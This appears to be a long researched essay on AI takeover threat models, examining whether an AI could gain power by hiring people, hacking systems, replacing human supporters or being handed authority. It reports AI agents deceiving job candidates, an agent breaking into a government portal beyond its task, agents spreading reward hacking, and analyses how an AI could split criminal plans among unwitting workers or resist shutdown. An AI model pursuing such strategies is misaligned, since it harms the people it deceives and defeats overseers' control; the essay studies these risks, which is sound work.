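Identity checks on such sites apply mostly to workers. YeckehZaare found that workers were asked to prove who they were in 30.9% of listings. Workers learned much less about the customer. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels.

Permanent staff are harder to recruit than people who run errands, but Luna hired two full-time shop workers after advertising and holding phone interviews. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* says Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna evidently expected some of them to mind, so in those cases it relied on their ignorance as well as on the wage. The workers also had a safeguard that a rogue AI could not easily offer,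 because Andon Labs was their legal employer, guaranteed their pay and gave them full legal protection.

### Getting the work done

AI agents can buy physical labour as a service. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose AI managers could ask Andon Labs to restock them for a fee. Running a shop with staff is harder. Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI store manager, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. By August 2026 Luna had made sales but no profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). In September Slashdot linked to an SFGate report under a headline saying that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

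Luna's weaknesses were in administration. On a contractor website, it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and kept on an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training. Stan reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and that people at the firm then reviewed and carried out the decision. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

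At Andon's café in Stockholm, an AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also reports that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Vendo, the agent that refused the forged letter, lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then bought everything the night before the event.

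Forgetting a policy is probably a temporary problem, since Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more capable models have since appeared. Working at a distance is a more lasting problem, because a remote client knows only what it learns from cameras, documents and people. That may be why so many listings on RentAHuman ask for evidence. YeckehZaare found that 37.1% asked for photos and 26.6% for video. A photograph can confirm that a parcel is on a doorstep, but it is much less useful for checking whether a contractor has wired a building properly. For that, an AI would have to pay a second expert to inspect the work. Human clients often do this, so it adds expense without adding much social difficulty.

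### What a worker costs

A simple condition describes when someone will accept a job. The pay has to cover what the person could earn from the best alternative, something for the effort, and the expected cost of punishment:

pay ≥ alternative + effort + (perceived chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

Suppose a worker could earn at most $200 elsewhere, wants $50 for the effort, and would face $20,000 in fines and lost work if punished. If the worker thinks the chance of punishment is 1%, the lowest acceptable pay is $200 + $50 + 1% of $20,000, or $450. If the worker thinks the chance is 20%, it rises to $4,250. A budget of $1 million would pay for about 2,200 jobs at the lower price and 235 at the higher.

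An AI could therefore hire people cheaply for ordinary tasks but would have to pay much more for openly dangerous ones. Even $4,250 for a day's simple work might not be enough, because such a high offer may make the worker think the job is riskier and ask for more. Some people would refuse at any price because they object to the act and not just to the punishment.

Workers who underestimate the risk accept less pay, because the pay they demand depends on their own estimate of it. If the real chance of punishment is 20% but the worker believes it is 1%, the job costs $450, and the worker unknowingly bears $3,800 of expected punishment that the pay doesn't cover.

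Loyalty also lowers the pay a worker will accept. Someone who values serving the client's cause at $1,000 will do the $4,250 job for $3,250, and a sufficiently devoted follower will do it for nothing. A client with the charisma to inspire such loyalty saves very little on a $25 errand but a great deal on work that could send someone to prison. So an AI without charisma could still buy routine labour as cheaply as anyone else.

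The client's reputation also matters. If workers expect to be paid only half the time, the client has to offer $900 for the $450 job. An AI that always paid promptly would have an advantage over many RentAHuman customers without needing to be likeable.

### Workers who ask questions

Hired people ask what a job is for, talk about it at home and sometimes go to the police. The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number who know. If 100 workers understand a criminal plan and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A worker who understands the plan can also repeatedly ask for more money to stay quiet.

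Most workers never learn what their work is for. A courier doesn't know why a customer wants a parcel, and a machinist may never see the finished product. JURIST warns that an agent can split a plan among many anonymous workers so that each sees only a harmless errand. If 1,000 people know so little that each has a one in 10,000 chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is about 90%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that how much workers know can matter more than how many there are. A human conspirator usually needs some trusted deputies to coordinate the separate tasks. An AI could do that itself, so fewer people might need to understand the plan.

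Hiding the aim from workers has drawbacks. Mona's baristas could prevent a mess with the eggs because they knew what she was trying to cook, but workers who don't know the aim can't point out that the plan won't work. Banks and platforms also see many transactions at once, even if each worker sees only one. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to the 303 listings on RentAHuman. The rules flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm, and the site had no such screening at the time. A careful client could word its listings to get past simple rules, but would find it harder to hide a pattern of spending worth billions of dollars.

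Some orders also reveal their purpose however carefully the client words them. In the discussion under *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one commenter doubts that an AI chief executive would really control its company, since it could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Another replies that an AI running a company like Google could buy up makers of military robots without giving a reason, and people would invent plausible explanations. Both could be right. Buying a robot factory is a normal business decision, and its staff would go on building robots for the new owner, but their ordinary wages would not be enough to make them turn the robots on the government. For that, the AI would need people who were loyal, frightened or extraordinarily well paid, or machines that could carry out the order without them.

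## What could an AI gain by breaking into computer systems?

An AI that breaks into computers can take things it would otherwise have to buy or request. A computer carries out the commands of anyone who has the right password or finds the right flaw, even if its owner has never heard of them. Intrusion therefore seems to be among the least socially demanding methods an AI could use.

An AI could steal money. In February 2025 hackers stole digital currency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. An AI that stole as much would still have trouble spending it. Stolen computing power might be more useful, since the AI could run copies of itself on machines its developer doesn't control. It could also steal information, such as passwords for other systems, secrets to use for blackmail, or the plans of people trying to stop it. Some computers control pumps,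 circuit breakers and factory machines, which an intruder could damage or threaten to damage.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts

Governments have already damaged equipment by breaking into computer systems, but it took skilled people a long time. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges break at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Journalists traced the program to an American and Israeli operation that began around 2006, though neither government has admitted it. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core programmers had worked on it for about six months, not counting testers and managers. The planners also needed experts on the plant, and centrifuges of the same type to practise on.

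The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody probably had to carry the program in. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence did it. If so, the attack depended on winning over a well-placed person, which is near the top of the scale. It also achieved less than its fame suggests. Iran went on enriching uranium after the attack, and by 2011 it was running more centrifuges than before.

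On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had got in more than six months earlier by emailing infected documents to staff, and had spent the time learning how the companies worked. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's supply for about an hour. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over these and other attacks. The first attack took months of preparation, but both outages lasted only hours, and the Ukrainian companies still ran the grid afterwards.

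### What AI agents have broken into

AI systems can now do much of this work by themselves, at least in tests. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

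The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also tested it without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The missing safeguards matter a great deal when judging what a criminal could do with the public version, but they matter less than the missing security team when judging what an AI could do against its developer's wishes.

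Tests on industrial equipment have given less consistent results. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory, where they met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery within minutes. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models produced complete attack plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models only had to plan. Preparing an attack like Stuxnet might no longer take a team of specialists months, but neither test shows that an AI could carry one out against a real, guarded plant.

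People still directed the best-documented real campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

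Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs at Zero Energy, which suggests that the obstacle has since become smaller.

The spies did have to deceive Claude itself. Its training made it likely to refuse harmful work, so they posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. An AI that wanted to break in for its own purposes could skip that step.

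On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that nobody had chosen as a target. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent, which was internal and lacked the safeguards of public models, was supposed to be researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access.

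The agent seems to have wanted figures for its research, and nothing suggests it was seeking power. But it broke in without talking to anyone, and people took a long time to notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the email went unnoticed for another day and a half.

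AI companies are vulnerable too. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into systems for sales, human resources and IT. They used flaws in other companies' software and reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Anthropic replied that its monitoring had caught some of the activity, that it had blocked the agents the same day, and that Cathedral was exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

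Anthropic also said that the agents had not reached its source code, customers' conversations with Claude or its models' weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The weights matter most for a takeover, because an AI that wanted to run elsewhere would have to copy its own weights there. Salary records would be much less useful, though they might help an AI work out whom to bribe.

These incidents could be unusual, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees many more attacks than any one company. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to its assessment, summarised by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would prevent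 nearly everything the agency has seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

That assessment is mostly about criminals and spies with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It is less reassuring about the strongest models, because Zero Energy's designers followed many of the recommended practices and the NCSC reviewed their design. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

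### How often do intruders have to fool someone?

Many intruders get in by tricking an employee, for example by calling the help desk or emailing a link to a fake login page. If most break-ins started like this, an AI with no social skill would struggle to carry them out.

The best current figures suggest that about one in six intrusions begin with phishing. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches, found that software flaws were the way in for 32% of intrusions in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives someone by phone, accounted for 11%, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Email phishing accounted for another 6%, down from 14% the year before, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The two kinds of phishing total 17%.

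According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this percentage covers only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruders got in. It leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed and counts a trivial theft the same as a disastrous one. It probably also understates the role of deception, since some intruders use passwords that they or other criminals got earlier by tricking someone.

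Other counts are higher. SecurityWeek reports that 23% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated began with voice phishing and 15% with email phishing, but only 6% with software flaws. Cloud systems are computers and storage rented from a provider, so they are an obvious target for an AI looking for somewhere to run. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in over a third of the cases where the entry method was known. The two firms have different clients, and a few busy criminal gangs can change the figures from one quarter to the next.

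Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* repeats a much larger figure from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that 62% of breaches had a "human element". That figure includes users' own mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and counts human involvement at any stage of a breach, not only at the start. In Verizon's 2025 edition, phishing and similar tricks played a part in only 23% of breaches, according to DomainTools. For 2026, NINJIO, which sells security training, puts social engineering at 16% of breach patterns, close to Mandiant's figure.

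An AI that couldn't deceive anyone would therefore lose some ways of breaking in, but it could still exploit software flaws, the most common way in by both Mandiant's overall count and Verizon's. If it could deceive people even a little, it could use nearly every method. A help desk clerk's second thoughts the day after a call hardly matter, because the caller already has access.

The caller can also try again with someone else. If each call has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 calls works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A leader who won over only 2% of an audience would have failed, but an intruder may need only one success. Organisations can reduce the odds by encouraging staff to report such calls. If one in five of the people who refuse raise the alarm, and the first alarm ends the campaign, the caller's chance of getting in falls to about 9%. These numbers are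 only illustrative, but alert staff could greatly reduce the chance that a mediocre liar succeeds through repeated attempts.

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, and Google Cloud reports a median of 122 days before such a case is discovered. This takes more social skill than deceiving a help desk by phone, because the worker has to get through interviews and deal with colleagues for months. But it doesn't take charisma, which would probably attract unwelcome attention.

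### From access to lasting control

An intruder with access can read data or operate a system, but a takeover would also require that the owners be unable to get the system back. Owners can usually regain control by changing the passwords, restoring the data from backups, unplugging the machines or, as in Ukraine, working the switches by hand. Access to a ministry's computers also gives no authority over its officials, who might follow a forged order, but only until one of them checks with the minister.

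This makes hacking a weaker route to takeover, not just a slower one, because more break-ins of the same kind would not solve the problem. The AI would need something to stop people from taking their systems back, such as weapons, a threat they believed, or their willingness to leave it in charge.

Threats can work without charm. In May 2021 criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down and paid the criminals about $4.4 million in bitcoin. But the pipeline was running again within a week, and US authorities soon recovered most of the bitcoin. The criminals had demanded a sum the company could easily afford. An AI that demanded permanent control of a country would give its victims much more reason to resist, and they might doubt that it would leave them alone if they gave in.

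Defenders also find intruders and throw them out. Google Cloud gives a median of 14 days before discovery across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and 122 days for espionage. A simple calculation shows what this does to an AI that is collecting stolen computers:

computers held = computers captured per day × average days before the owner takes each one back

If the AI captures 100 servers a day and keeps each for an average of 14 days, its total levels off at 1,400. If owners took one day to respond, it would never hold more than about 100. A quick response therefore limits how many servers the AI can hold, which is worse for the AI than a delay. The limit would probably be lower for the specialised chips that run large AI models, since they are expensive and their owners monitor their use closely.

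But the AI could gain more before it is caught by working faster, and an agent that needs hours to break in has plenty of time before a typical owner notices. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Removing an intruder also can't undo everything. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the 2025 espionage campaign and banning accounts, but the spies kept whatever they had already copied, and they had apparently passed some of their access on to other teams. Finding an AI before it spread could stop it altogether, but if it had already copied itself to a computer that nobody was checking, removing it from other networks would only slow it down.

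Sabotage could also hurt the AI itself, which needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to fit them. If it blacked out a country, its own data centres there would shut down when their generators ran out of fuel, probably within days. For an AI that still depends on human industry, this comes close to ruling out widespread destruction as a way of gaining control. It could still steal, spy or carry out narrow attacks like Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges without cutting off the power. But its largest threats would be less believable, because carrying them out would hurt the AI too. An AI with its own power stations and robots to maintain them would not have this problem, but people would first have to build those things or let it build them.

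## Would an AI need followers, as human rulers do?

To hold power for long, an AI would need soldiers, officials and workers, or machines that could do their jobs. Human rulers have never had such machines, and one person can't patrol a city, fight a war, collect taxes and run the power stations, so every ruler has depended on people who could refuse to obey.

Selectorate theory describes what rulers have to do for these people. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say, at least on paper, in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. It might be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. Rulers stay in power by keeping the coalition's members better off than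 they would expect to be under a rival.

A simplified calculation shows why a small coalition is cheap. Suppose a state has $1 billion to spend, a selectorate of 100,000 and a winning coalition of 1,000. A rival who promised to share out all the money would be offering $1 million to each member of a new coalition. But a current member who defects might not get a place in it. If the rival picks members at random from the selectorate, the chance is 1%, so the offer is worth only $10,000. The ruler can keep all 1,000 members for slightly more than $10 million and do what he likes with the rest. In general:

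cost of keeping the coalition = revenue × coalition ÷ selectorate

With a coalition of 50,000, the cost rises to $500 million. The theory predicts that a ruler who needs this many supporters will spend more on things everyone can use, such as roads and courts, because paying so many people separately is expensive. The cost falls towards zero as the coalition shrinks. Political scientists disagree about how well the data support the theory, since nobody can count a winning coalition directly, but it is hard to deny that a ruler who needs fewer supporters can stay in power while pleasing fewer people.

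Besides paying supporters, rulers can keep them through fear, the authority of an office, or devotion, which charisma can inspire. Devoted followers are more likely to stay when the money runs out. Fear alone isn't enough, because a ruler needs people willing to threaten others for him. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741, a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals, but he has to lead his guards by their opinion. Most rulers therefore combine several methods, and many have ruled with very little charisma.

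### The Kapp Putsch

A coup in Germany failed in 1920 because its leaders needed more than soldiers. On 13 March, about 5,000 armed men marched into Berlin to overthrow the elected government. Army leaders wouldn't fire on the rebels, so the ministers fled, and a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. He held the capital, and no troops there opposed him.

The unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike. About 12 million people joined, and Berlin lost its gas, water, electricity and trains. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He resigned after four days and later fled to Sweden. A more inspiring leader might have won over some of the strikers and officials. But Kapp could also have stayed in power if he had been able to run Berlin without them.

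Some coups have succeeded with very few men. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions one by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by ten in Ghana in 1981. These small groups won because everyone else stood aside. People may do so because they fear bloodshed, think the coup is popular, or don't understand what is happening until it is over. An AI might likewise need only a small force if most people did nothing.

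### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

In a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and his co-authors say they think AI could remove the need for human supporters. Their argument starts from the fact that human supporters can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. Dismissing a prosecutor took only one willing person, but a coup needs many more, and soldiers have often refused to take part.

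The argument next assumes that AI becomes able to do these people's jobs. Such systems would surpass top human experts at skills such as planning, weapons design and hacking, and would control robots well enough to replace soldiers and labourers. If they used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does, the largest AI company could run an estimated one million to 10 billion copies by 2030. Armies would then adopt them for fear of falling behind their rivals, and governments would adopt them to save money or get around uncooperative staff.

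Someone then has to gain control of the machines. A head of state might insist that military robots obey his orders, or a company boss might secretly train the firm's models to serve him and to pass this loyalty on to each new generation. Someone with much better AI than everyone else could hack the army's robots or secretly build new ones. Not every military unit has to be automated, since a few units have often been enough to seize power.

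After the coup, people would achieve much less by refusing to work. Robots could run the power stations that Berlin's strikers shut down, and software could do the work of the civil servants who ignored Kapp. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him, so what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition would shrink to almost nobody.

Davidson and colleagues give persuasion a minor part. They count it among the abilities that would help, and in one of their stories a president wins landslides with perfectly targeted messages. But they leave a coup by "powerful super-persuasion" out of their main analysis and concentrate on who controls the machines.

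They write about people who seize power with AI, and only part of their argument applies to an AI acting for itself. A hacked robot would obey an AI as readily as it would obey a general. They also compare a model with a secret loyalty to one that hides its own aims, since both would have to pass the same tests. They suggest that a leader might stage a successful coup with AI systems whose aims he had misjudged, and then lose power to them.

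But an AI holds no office that would entitle it to command an army. A president can openly demand that the army's robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief, and people may find it hard to argue against this. The same demand from an AI would cause alarm, so the AI would have to be running inside the robots already, break into them, or act through a human proxy who held the office. Once he controlled the robots, the proxy might decide that he no longer needed the AI.

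### Factories, power and repair

Machines that replace soldiers still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people run most of the industry that supplies them. A machine that prints the most advanced chips contains about 100,000 parts, which come from a supply chain of thousands of firms. Robots might eventually do this work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they accept that robots must improve a great deal to match people at every task.

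An AI would need some of these people much sooner than others. Its data centres would soon stop without electricity, but its chips would last longer. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made more, about half would still work after six and a half years. The AI would need power engineers immediately but would have years to find a substitute for the chip factories. It might use simpler manufacturing methods that people avoid as slow and expensive.

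An AI could need these workers without needing followers, because people often work for governments they despise. Power engineers need wages, and their families need electricity. The strikers of 1920 knew there had been a coup and had an alternative government to support. An AI could make a strike less likely by leaving the existing government in office and giving orders through the usual managers, so that workers might not know anything had changed.

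People could still stop the AI if they found out about its plans and acted together, so it would have a reason to keep them content, frightened or ignorant, and charisma would help with that. An AI could also wait until people had automated the power stations and factories for commercial reasons, but waiting would give its developers more time to discover its plans or replace it with a newer model.

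### Would AI supporters need persuading?

If an AI's soldiers and officials were other AI systems, it might not have to win them over. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy sought power, others might too. But copies can behave differently when they have different instructions and information, and models from other companies might have different aims.

Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to buy robots trained to take part in coups. They worry more about robots that have never encountered a coup and keep obeying orders during one. Anyone planning a coup would therefore want to know in advance which systems would go along with it, just as human plotters want to know which officers would. They might also look for arguments that work on the machines, such as a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously. This would be persuasion, and possibly manipulation,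 but it wouldn't require the machines to admire anyone.

Experiments from November 2026 suggest that AI agents can influence one another without making an argument. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, based on six frontier models, to see whether they would copy one another's cheating. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat to get past the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't do the task as specified.

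In an experiment with one OpenAI model, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents using the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and no work was marked as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

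The cheater's example influenced other agents more than anything it said. When the cheater also recommended the trick in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

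This is weak evidence about whether AI systems would join forces to seize power. The agents copied a trick that helped them finish their own work. They didn't have to keep a secret, take a risk for one another or pursue a common goal for months. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

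The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If an AI tried to recruit models from several companies, one of them might therefore report it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading among agents outside such experiments too. It considers the strength of the effect unclear, partly because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

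### Power that people hand over

An AI might not need supporters to gain power if people handed it over because the AI was useful. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people connect the best available AI to anything it can improve, and that an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably be the best one available. It would therefore already be running much of the economy when it became dangerous.

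The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AI to trade shares. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows them all without checking. If the AI really is better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, so competition rewards people who stop checking the AI's recommendations.

That is true only while the AI is reliable. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software that nobody stopped in time. Where mistakes are that expensive, firms have a reason to keep checking, and regulators can require it. But as an AI improves, checkers find fewer mistakes, and their salaries become harder to justify.

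Once people rely on an AI, they also find it hard to switch off. MIRI imagines a hospital that saves 200 lives a week with AI, compared with 100 before. Going back to the old methods would mean letting 100 more patients die each week. A whole country would find it harder still, because many people would have to agree that the AI was dangerous enough to justify the harm of switching it off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead.

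The essay probably goes too far in treating an emergency shutdown as a fantasy. In early 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, at enormous cost, because of a virus that many people had only just heard of. But those governments could see hospitals filling up, and they would have much less reason to shut down an AI that was still curing patients.

People in these examples trust an AI because it works, not because it has charisma. A hospital that found a better system would switch to it, as drivers change navigation apps, whereas a devoted follower would be reluctant to leave a leader. People can also grow attached to an AI they rely on. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Such attachment could make it harder to withdraw an AI that had become dangerous. But a bank or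 a power company could come to depend on an AI that none of its staff liked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from single organisations to the economy and the state, which people influence partly because they are needed. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and people's spending of that pay gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI did the work, people would earn less of the money, and firms would have less reason to please them.

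The same could happen to governments. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' work and cooperation less. Davidson and colleagues compare it to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to the public. Each change also makes the next easier, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing the law. None of this requires an AI to plan it or to want power.

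Rights can also protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, for example, but politicians court them because they vote. It is less certain that rights would protect people if nobody's labour were needed, because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials count the votes and pay the pensions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes another assumption, that progress in AI continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

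### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, much as people do for self-driving cars, that if an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people can, keeping people in control is irrational or even wrong. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well.

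Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

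His distinction is reasonable, but an AI that does enough tasks can end up governing. An AI that decides every claim for welfare benefits, by criteria that no official understands, is in effect setting welfare policy, even though each decision is a single task. The Straits Times also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. People can still choose what to build, but a company that relies on an AI for so much of its work would find it hard to stop using it. Amodei wants people to supervise this kind of work closely, because AI that builds its own successors could improve faster than anyone can control.

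Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Five days after the Axios story, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative. He writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

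Others expect a handover to AI without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was not his "preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry agree about the handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An AI wouldn't need charm to win over people who already think its rule is inevitable.

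### When a handover is a takeover

A handover is a takeover if people lose control without meaning to and can't get it back. Intention is hardest to judge when only some people have agreed. If the staff of one company put an AI in charge of the world, it would be a takeover for everyone else, because almost none of them would have intended it. It would also be a takeover if voters chose an AI that had lied about its aims, because they meant to give power to a different kind of system. If nearly everyone knowingly and freely chose permanent rule by an AI, it would not be a takeover in this sense, though it could still be a terrible mistake, and their grandchildren would have had no say.

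People who have the legal right to take control back from an AI may still be unable to do so, but they can find out by trying. A hospital that worked without its AI for one day a month would learn what it would lose by giving the AI up, and its doctors would stay in practice.

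## Is it a mistake to expect an AI to be socially inept?

Some people dismiss the danger of an AI takeover because they expect a machine to be bad with people. They picture it as a brilliant, awkward engineer who could design a weapon but wouldn't notice when someone lied to him. People could flatter such an AI, bluff it or turn its helpers against it. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Hollywood version of this character, the "smart one" who plays chess or invents things but lacks charisma, common sense or emotional intelligence.

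Some real AI systems are socially inept, such as Claudius, the AI shopkeeper that customers and journalists talked into giving away goods. If every AI were this inept, people could protect themselves by making sure that any plan for gaining power had to get past a suspicious person. That protection could fail if some AIs are much better with people than Claudius was.

### Is charisma a kind of intelligence?

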